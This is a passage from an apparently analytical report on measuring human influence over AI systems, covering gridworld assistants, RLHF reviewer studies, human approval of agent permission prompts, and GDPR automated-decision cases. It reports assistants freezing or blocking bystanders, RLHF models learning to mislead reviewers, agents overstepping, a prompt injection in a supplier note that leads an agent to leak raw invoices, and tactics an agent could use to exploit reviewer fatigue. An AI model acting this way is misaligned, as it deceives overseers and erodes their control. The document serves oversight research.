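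Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout they trained the assistant on two objectives, the user's empowerment and goal inference, which is their term for helping the user reach its current goal. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander. After training, they estimated the bystander's empowerment over an episode and counted the layout as a case of disempowerment if that estimate was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

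| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses influence: empowerment training | Bystander loses influence: goal-inference training |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference for the two assistants that had to stand next to a box to move it, but it made a large difference for the other two.

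Rates near 50% are hard to interpret because the paper counts any loss, however small. If training made no systematic difference, chance variation in the estimates would produce an apparent loss in roughly half the layouts. The 96% rate is far above that. The 31% and 27% rates mean that in most layouts the bystander did at least as well as it would have with a random assistant.

Yang and colleagues examined some of the layouts with the largest losses. An assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it, but only in some training runs. In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goals never appeared there.

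Whether the bystander in the corner lost anything depends on the baseline. The bystander is worse off with the trained assistant than with a random one, which sometimes moves the box by accident. But the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant, since the box would then have stayed where it was. An influence floor that only required people to keep the influence they had before the AI arrived would therefore let the assistant leave the bystander in the corner.

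The paper also proves a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. A trade-off action is one that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes five more trade-off actions over an episode than a random one would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, the bystander loses at least 1.5 bits. The bystander then ends up worse off unless the assistant's other actions restore that much. This is close to simple arithmetic, but it shows that the loss depends on how often the assistant takes trade-off actions as well as on how many the layout allows.

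Giving the assistant more abilities did not always make things worse for the bystander. With empowerment training, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant was less likely to get in the bystander's way because it had more ways to help the user. However, these assistants differed in their available actions, not in how thoroughly they searched for a good policy, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of more optimization pressure.

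### Why freezing split the two objectives

Giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate from 58% to 96% under goal inference. Under empowerment training, the rate went from 31% to 27%, a change well within sampling error. In the layout that Yang and colleagues examined, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander whenever it tried to move while the user was nearby.

The paper's hypothesis is that an assistant trained to get the user to a particular square freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements can interfere with that goal. An assistant trained on empowerment has less to gain from freezing the bystander because of how the computer estimates the user's empowerment. The computer tries each move the user could make, has everyone move at random for two more steps, and records where the user ends up. This estimate already assumes that the bystander moves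 at random, so freezing the actual bystander does little to improve the assistant's score.

If this explanation is right, the bystander was protected by a mistake in the model, which treated it as wandering when it was actually walking towards its goal. A more accurate estimate would account for the bystander being about to cross the user's path, and might give the empowerment-trained assistant a reason to freeze it too.

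The choice of baseline may also have helped. An assistant that acts at random sometimes freezes the bystander, so a trained assistant that rarely does so compares well with it. This makes the 96% more striking, because the assistants trained on goal inference nearly always left the bystander with less influence than the random assistant did.

The way empowerment is estimated also affects what counts as a loss. Yang and colleagues define the bystander's empowerment using the assistant's learned behaviour, but in their published algorithm every agent, including the assistant, moves at random during the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on where the bystander and the boxes are, not on how the assistant would respond to the bystander's movements. An assistant that stayed out of the way until the bystander approached its goal, then blocked it, might show very little loss. Armstrong's robot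 exploited a similar mismatch, because its penalty was based on assumed behaviour that never took place.

### Giving the bystander some weight

The obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 separate layouts where a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The assistant trained on the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest.

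As a result, the user earned significantly fewer points across the 106 layouts, and the bystander earned significantly more. In one layout that the paper shows in detail, both still did better than with a random assistant.

The sum weighted the user and the bystander equally, and Yang and colleagues say that the experiment cannot determine what the weights should be. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander could take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

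An assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence can also leave the bystander with less. Suppose each has 2 bits, and an action would raise the user to 3.5 bits and reduce the bystander to 1. The sum would rise from 4 to 4.5, so the assistant takes the action. A floor of 2 bits for the bystander would rule it out, however much the user gained.

### A robot, a key and a door

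In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested their metric, which counts the goals a person could reach. The world was again a small grid, with one robot and one simulated human. The human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door but couldn't open the door. The robot didn't know about the green square. Every open square counted as a possible goal, and the robot's only objective was to increase the human's long-term power.

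In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door, and moved out of the way so the human could get through. The metric rewards each of these steps. To use invented figures, a human who can reach 4 squares on one side of the door has about 2 bits of power. Opening up 4 more squares raises her power to about 3 bits, and a robot that stays in the doorway brings it back down to 2.

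The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from the metric without guessing anyone's goal. It doesn't test whether the metric still works when the robot has a reason to satisfy it with as little effort as possible. The robot had no other objective, so it gave up nothing by helping, and opening the door was the only obvious way to raise the score. The experiment also didn't test the parts of the formula that protect the least powerful person, because it included only one human.

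The robot's model of the human was also guaranteed to be accurate, because the simulated human in its training followed that model. The experiment therefore could not show what would happen if the model were wrong. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people, and their 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

### How much the choice of measure matters

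Goal-based power and empowerment might not differ much in ordinary situations. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares them by simulating 1,000 random environments, without training an agent. Each environment has 50 situations in which a person chooses among eight actions that can lead to five outcomes.

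They scored each situation on empowerment, on a quantity calculated from goal-based power that ranks these situations in the same order as that power does, and on "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best situation in 57.8% of environments, and goal-based power and goal revelation did so in 41.8%.

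Two random picks out of 50 would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the situation with the most power scored higher on goal revelation than about 96% of the others. In these environments, an AI that chose the best situation by one measure would usually do fairly well by another.

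However, the simulation made agreement more likely because every outcome was something the person might want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also constructed a case where some outcomes are not. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and an assistant can offer her one of two interfaces. The first lets her reach any of the four goals. The second blocks all four and gives her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about.

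| Interface | Empowerment | Chance of reaching a goal she pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to her goals | 3.7 bits | 100% |
| Board of seven switches | 9 bits | 0% |

At each step she can flip one of the seven switches or leave them alone. These eight choices give her 3 bits per step, or 9 bits over three steps. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will give her the board. A floor of 3.7 bits doesn't prevent this, because both interfaces meet it. Under that floor, an AI that would do better on its own objective if she reached none of her goals would also choose the board.

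Goal revelation misses a different kind of failure. Suppose a person has two goals, and 90% of the time an interface gives her the one she pursues. If someone swaps the connections so that pursuing either goal produces the other, she never gets what she wants. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal from the outcome as well as before, so the score stays at 0.9 bits.

### What a simulated person leaves out

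Researchers can observe effective influence in a grid by restarting it, giving the bystander a different goal, and seeing whether anything changes. They can't rerun decisions in a company or a ministry this way. Training an assistant in one layout of Disempower-Grid takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so Yang and colleagues could repeat it across hundreds of layouts. A few clear cases are enough to show that an assistant can take influence from a bystander without being trained to.

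The percentages don't carry over to offices or hospitals, because they depend on how the program generates the layouts, and a different method could produce very different rates. This program first boxes in the user, which gives the assistant something useful to do, and then keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path.

The simulated bystander also does not complain, learn to avoid the assistant, or give up. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept its behaviour fixed to show that the problem can arise in the simplest setting, and they left the study of adaptive bystanders to future work. Real people might defend themselves better, or they might give up.

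The assistants in these grids take away human influence by physical means, such as standing in a gap or leaving a box in place. Token sign-offs can't arise there because nobody reads or signs anything. To study token sign-offs, researchers have to train an AI on the judgements of people who review its work.

### Training on approval

Developers already train language models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers people prefer. Approval here resembles an influence measure based on sign-offs, except that training pushes it as high as possible instead of only to a threshold.

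*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. The researchers trained language models with a standard form of RLHF, then gave the models' answers to people who had three to ten minutes to decide whether each was correct. The tasks were question answering (QuALITY) and programming (APPS). For both, the researchers had correct labels to compare with people's verdicts.

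After training, the models were better at persuading people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers (the false positive rate) increased by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. Nobody had tried to make the models misleading, and the paper found that probing, which had worked for detecting deliberately deceptive models, did not generalize to this unintended deception.

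In a hypothetical example, reviewers see 100 proposals, 50 good and 50 bad, and a floor on approval requires them to approve at least 65.

| | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 |
| After training | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 |

The AI now passes, even though its proposals are no better and the reviewers stop fewer of the bad ones. The approval figures would be the same if the reviewers had instead approved ten more good proposals.

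These results show that ordinary training can create a gap between approval and correctness without anyone intending it. They come from 2024 models and reviewers working under time pressure, so they don't establish how often this happens in current systems.

Approval can also rise because the work has improved. In the study by Ellis and colleagues, programmers accepted a larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions and deleted less of the code they had accepted. The drop in deletions would be surprising if the suggestions had only looked better. In both studies, the researchers could tell persuasive work from good work only because they checked something besides approval.

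### The missing test of a floor

None of these experiments imposes an explicit floor on human influence and then checks effective influence separately. Heitzig and Potham suggest such a floor but did not test it.

An older experiment came fairly close to limiting power, though it involved only AI agents. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents to earn points while keeping any one teammate from having too much power over the others. They define a teammate's power over an agent as how many points the agent could lose if the teammate acted against it for one step. Each agent's score is its points minus λ times this power, where λ sets how heavily power is penalized.

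In their simplest game, an agent can choose a risky move that earns 3 points but lets its teammate take away all 3, or a safe move that earns 2. The risky move is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent plays safe if λ is above one third. In a more complicated kitchen game, their training methods also reduced power compared with training on points alone, and avoided catastrophic losses when one agent stopped following its usual policy.

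A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a fixed limit. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the risky move earns 6 points, all of which the teammate could take. The move is still worth 3 points after the penalty, so the agent accepts the risk. A rule that no teammate may have more than 1 point of power would exclude the move regardless of its reward.

Li and Dennis also explain why the penalty has to apply in every situation, not just at the start. They imagine workers who avoid forming an assembly line because any one of them could then halt production. If the penalty covers only the initial plan, the workers no longer have a reason to avoid the assembly line once one of them misbehaves, so they form it just when it is most dangerous. An influence floor checked only at the AI's launch would have a similar weakness, because the AI would have no reason to restore people's influence once they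 had lost it.

Disempower-Grid contains most of what a real test would need. Researchers could train an assistant to earn points for the user, while rejecting any policy that lowers the bystander's estimated empowerment below a threshold. They could then give the bystander a range of new goals and count how many it reaches. If the estimate stayed above the threshold while the count fell, the assistant would have met the threshold without preserving the bystander's influence. Repeating the test with longer training would show whether more optimization widens the gap between estimated and actual influence.

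For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs only two figures from the records: how often people get the outcome they are pursuing, and how often they would get it by chance. If there are four possible goals and one comes about each time, the chance rate is 25%. People who succeed 90% of the time clearly have some influence over which goal comes about, while those who succeed 25% of the time may have none. The check requires a record of what each person was trying to do, which is hard to get outside a laboratory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present the result as a measurement rather than a training target, since an AI rewarded for the success rate would have a reason to influence which goals people pursue or which ones are recorded.

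## Experiments with people who review AI actions

Most recent evidence on how carefully people review what they approve concerns AI agents. These systems carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before a risky step, an agent typically shows a permission prompt, which a person approves or refuses.

### Why an approval rate proves little

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gave a figure of 97%. By these figures, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%.

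Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. Refusals would also fall if the agent got better, or if users changed which commands reached them. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. The approval rate doesn't count the commands that people approved in advance in these ways.

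Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 30 of them harmful. One reviewer reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. Another reads nothing and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the commands. A planted-error test distinguishes the two reviewers by adding known bad proposals to each one's queue and counting how many each refuses.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful commands refused, out of 30 | Planted commands refused, out of 100 |
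|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every command | 97% | 30 | 100 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97% | About 1 | About 3 |

In practice nobody knows the figures in the third column, because nobody has labelled the agent's own commands as harmful or safe, though the tester does know which commands are planted. A good test also records how often people refuse sound proposals, since somebody who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

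### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran such a test to compare people with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks commands and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

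The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

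Adding human review as a second check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random, and people who click quickly may also get through more prompts. Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they already missed about 83% of those near the start.

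The testers' own files were not at stake, and developers may look harder when theirs are. Developers do catch some dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

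Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, which it published in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its individual and team plans. The same post promotes longer autonomous sessions, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Before the company published its evaluations, Anthropic's Cat Wu said, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that the main risks were far lower than with the average human reviewer. This commercial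 interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and small design choices can't explain a gap between 14% and 89%. But the classifier was built to block dangerous commands, so clearly dangerous commands are a favourable test for it. Its advantage could be much smaller where the danger depends on what the user meant.

This result is a problem for an influence floor based on sign-offs. Requiring a human to approve every command would forbid auto mode and keep manual approval, which stopped far fewer dangerous commands. The user still has some influence in auto mode, because the classifier judges commands partly by what the user has asked for. But Anthropic writes the classifier's default rules, so some influence passes from the user to Anthropic.

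### What a prompt leaves out

Some bad proposals would get past even a reviewer who read every prompt carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains raw invoices, because the agent copied them there several steps earlier.

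Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful proposals. They compared four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
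| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With more information, reviewers approved roughly half as many harmful proposals, but they also refused a few more legitimate ones and took about twice as long. The last row is the researchers' own design, and its advantage over the full log could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not preregister their analyses.

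Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful proposals, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half of the proposals they saw were harmful, which gave them reason to be suspicious. A developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one. The table is therefore probably a better guide to how much prompts differ than to how many harmful proposals people would catch at work.

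Public reports of coding agents misusing files suggest the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 of them and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often review works, because users don't normally file a report when it does.

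Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners said they weighed an action's risk, scope and fit with the task, and checked less under time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

### Plans and single commands

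Claude Code sometimes presents a whole plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may therefore have most of their influence at the planning stage. A plan is usually easier to understand than a shell command, it arrives before the agent has done the work, and changing it changes many later commands.

The two rates don't establish this by themselves, because a plan covers many steps. Suppose users would object to 3% of individual steps, independently of one another, and reject any plan that contains at least one such step. They would then reject a 16-step plan with probability

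> 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So the whole gap could arise even if people pay no more attention to plans than to commands. A rejection may also mean only that the user wants a small revision. To find out whether people review plans better than commands, researchers would have to plant bad examples of both.

Even so, a floor that counts every decision equally would undervalue plans, since one plan can decide more than the 99 commands that follow it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that agents should let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to do what the user refused.

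Also, approving a plan gives people influence only if the agent follows it. In the invoice example, the user approved a good task, and the agent later departed from it. People who review only plans need some way to check that the agent's actions match them.

### Fewer prompts, or rules set in advance

If attention is limited, asking people about fewer actions might give them more influence. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred. Routine prompts in the second system use up attention that the person needs for the dangerous action, even though that system looks safer.

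Anthropic's catch rates give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful and evenly spread. If a person reviews all 500 and catches 17% of the harmful ones in the first 50 and 5% of those after that, they stop about 0.6 harmful actions a day. If software instead selects the 40 most suspicious actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the person catches 17% of those 8, they stop about 1.4. This is more than twice as many with far less work, but still a small share of the 10.

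An experiment with shorter sessions found no such benefit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group decided every action. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the required actions and left the rest to the person. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

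| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18 | 40% |
| A model, then the person | 44 | 10 | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 11 | 60% |

The people in the second row saw only 10 prompts, 7 of them for actions nobody had requested, but did no better than those who saw all 18. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

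The rules did worse because people mostly used them to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Before the task, participants had said that the assistant should never take some of these actions. When their own rules led to prompts about those actions, they approved 24 out of 56. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may have approved the actions without considering them.

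All three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so a floor on self-reported control would not have detected the difference.

However, some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may be cases where people wanted the action even though they hadn't requested it. In the group that decided everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. The actions also had no real consequences.

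Yan cites AmPermBench, a stress test in which automated permission systems also missed some actions that exceeded an agent's authority when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

### Judging whether the machine is right

A reviewer who is alert and well informed still has to judge whether the proposal is any good. Researchers studied this before AI agents existed, using algorithms that give advice. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Yiling Chen, describes controlled experiments that she and Ben Green ran on lending and on releasing defendants before trial. Seeing an algorithm's risk score made people's decisions more biased and more risk-averse. The scores usually made their predictions more accurate, but in the first of these experiments people still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't reliably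 tell how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were.

Sele and Chugunova (2022), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found a similar trade-off in an online experiment. When participants had to delegate a decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm's recommendation to an equally accurate human one. Keeping a human in the loop raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate.

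People in these experiments influenced the outcome, often for the worse. A measure that only checked whether human decisions changed anything would rate their influence highly, even though people who can't tell good advice from bad are hardly informed, as effective influence requires them to be.

Training and information can help reviewers do better. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which they told participants exactly how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback on their own performance. Participants could then compare the algorithm's accuracy with their own, and they relied on it selectively. Designers of an influence floor could give reviewers the same kind of information if someone has measured how often the AI is right on the decisions in question.

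### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that people are poor reviewers. Good oversight takes attention, an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing, and skill in the underlying work. People who hand the work to an agent get less practice at it, follow it less closely and spend their time approving routine steps. They are then least prepared when something rare and serious goes wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this an irony of automation.

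Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, so training on their approvals favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which make later reviews even shallower. As in the RLHF experiments, this can happen without any developer intending it.

This position paper presents no new data, and the evidence it cites supports some steps of its argument better than others. One study measured brain activity while people wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. But those people were writing, not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is very different from the ability to spot a bad command. Interviews with experienced developers show that they assume code is correct if it passes its tests. That assumption is risky, but it doesn't show that the same developers used to review more carefully.

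*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on change over time. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

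Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, and they note that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they find nothing to fix, so better code would produce the same correlation. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Anthropic's approval rates have the same ambiguity, and planted errors would resolve it here too.

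The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the claim that attention fades within a session, though rest might restore it. The claim about lost skill is harder to test. Researchers would have to plant errors for the same reviewers over many months and compare those reviewers with similar people who kept doing the work themselves, which none of these studies did.

The differences between Hossain and colleagues' prompts suggest that tools matter a great deal. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but reply that no interface fixes an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and, like *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), planting known errors as a routine check.

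There is fairly strong evidence that people review agents' actions badly under current conditions. It is plausible that reviewing also makes them worse in the long run, but the evidence for this is still thin.

### Reviewers whom nobody was trying to fool

No AI in these experiments searched for proposals that its reviewers would approve by mistake. Anthropic's testers saw a command that was meant to look dangerous. Hossain and colleagues' harmful proposals involved an attacker, but the attacker did not adapt to the volunteers. Yan wrote the assistant's script in advance. The results are therefore a starting point for estimating how well human review would work under optimization pressure, but they do not show the worst case.

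Even crude strategies might help an AI get harmful actions approved much more often. If Anthropic's figures reflect fatigue, an agent could raise the approval rate for a dangerous command from 83% to about 95% by waiting until after the fiftieth prompt. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 55% of harmful proposals when given the short description and 24% when given the clearest one, so an agent seeking approval would use the short description if it could choose.

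Anthropic let Apollo Research, an AI safety company, search for weaknesses in its classifier by constructing attacks, and used the successful ones to strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not report a similar exercise with the human testers, who missed 86% of the dangerous commands before anyone had looked for what they were most likely to overlook.

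## Institutions required to keep a human involved

European law has contained something close to an influence floor since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Companies may still automate such decisions in a few situations, for example with the person's explicit consent, but they must let the person contest the result and have a human review it.

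Article 22 doesn't apply if a human already takes part in the decision, so a company can avoid its conditions by putting an employee at the end of the process. The company saves most if that employee works quickly. European data protection authorities foresaw this. Their guidelines rule out merely symbolic involvement and call for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola then went to court in Amsterdam, where judges had to decide how much a company must prove.

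### The risk team in Kraków

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes a case in which Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. A count of human sign-offs would therefore have been two for every closed account. Internal protocols also required those employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

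In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held, reversing a lower court, that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023; one of the chambers' barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer). The judges found that Uber had failed to explain what difference the employees in Kraków made, and they saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. They did not establish that the employees had ignored the files.

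For the fourth driver, however, the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened, because Uber had held an interview before closing the account.

An interview is better evidence than a signature, since drivers can mention facts that the software lacks. But a company could interview every driver and still follow the software regardless of what they said. The judges looked for evidence that would be harder to fake, namely examples or figures for drivers whose accounts the team kept or closed because of a conversation with them after a first warning and a temporary block. They had none, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. Like refusal rates, such figures would depend on how often the software was wrong.

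The court put the burden of proof on Uber, which may matter more for an influence floor than the particular evidence the court wanted. Uber controlled the records of its own review, so the drivers would probably have lost if they had been required to prove that nobody read their files.

### What a company gains by claiming a human decided

The drivers wanted an explanation as well as a ruling, and the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. According to Metikoš, the court required companies to disclose which factors they considered and how much weight each had overall, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. It also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties, which were accumulating at €4,000 a day (WageIndicator,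 *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, 2023).

But the appeal court limited this right to solely automated decisions. A company that adds a human reviewer, and can show that the reviewer has a little influence, no longer has to give the explanation, even if an algorithm still largely determines the decision. Metikoš finds this troubling and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was only partly automated. Under the Austrian reading, a company cannot avoid giving an explanation by pretending that a human decided.

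In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe a wider incentive to claim that a human is involved. When rules cover only fully automated systems, the claim is an easy way to avoid them. The paper defines humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible. Wilson and colleagues argue from the wording of the rules and do not count how many companies do this, so the paper is better evidence that companies have a motive to humanwash than that they do it.

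Courts can also widen the set of decisions that need a human. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, lists what the Amsterdam court treated as automated decisions on the two platforms: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for probable fraud and deactivating accounts. A company might have logged the first two as technical operations, but the court looked at how they affected drivers, which is a reasonable defence against relabelling. The drivers had already won part of this argument against Ola in 2021, when a Dutch court for the first time ordered a company to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

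Uber later received a much larger penalty for having no reviewer at all, a fine of €824,990,000 from the Dutch data protection authority in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

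Uber disputes part of this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022. The complaint that began the case dates from 2020, so the drivers waited six years for a decision, which is still not final.

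### When the human works for another company

In the Uber case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which one company calculated the score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely someone is to repay a loan, and a bank then decides whether to lend. When a person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it replied that the bank made the decisions.

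The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have had the score explained, because SCHUFA would not have owed an explanation and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

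This is close to a test of effective influence. The court looked at how far the outcome followed the score and did not treat the bank employee's signature as decisive. But it did not say how often a bank must depart from a score before its own staff count as the decision-makers. If regulators settled on a figure, such as 5% of applications, a bank could meet it by having its employees overrule the score only on the smallest loans.

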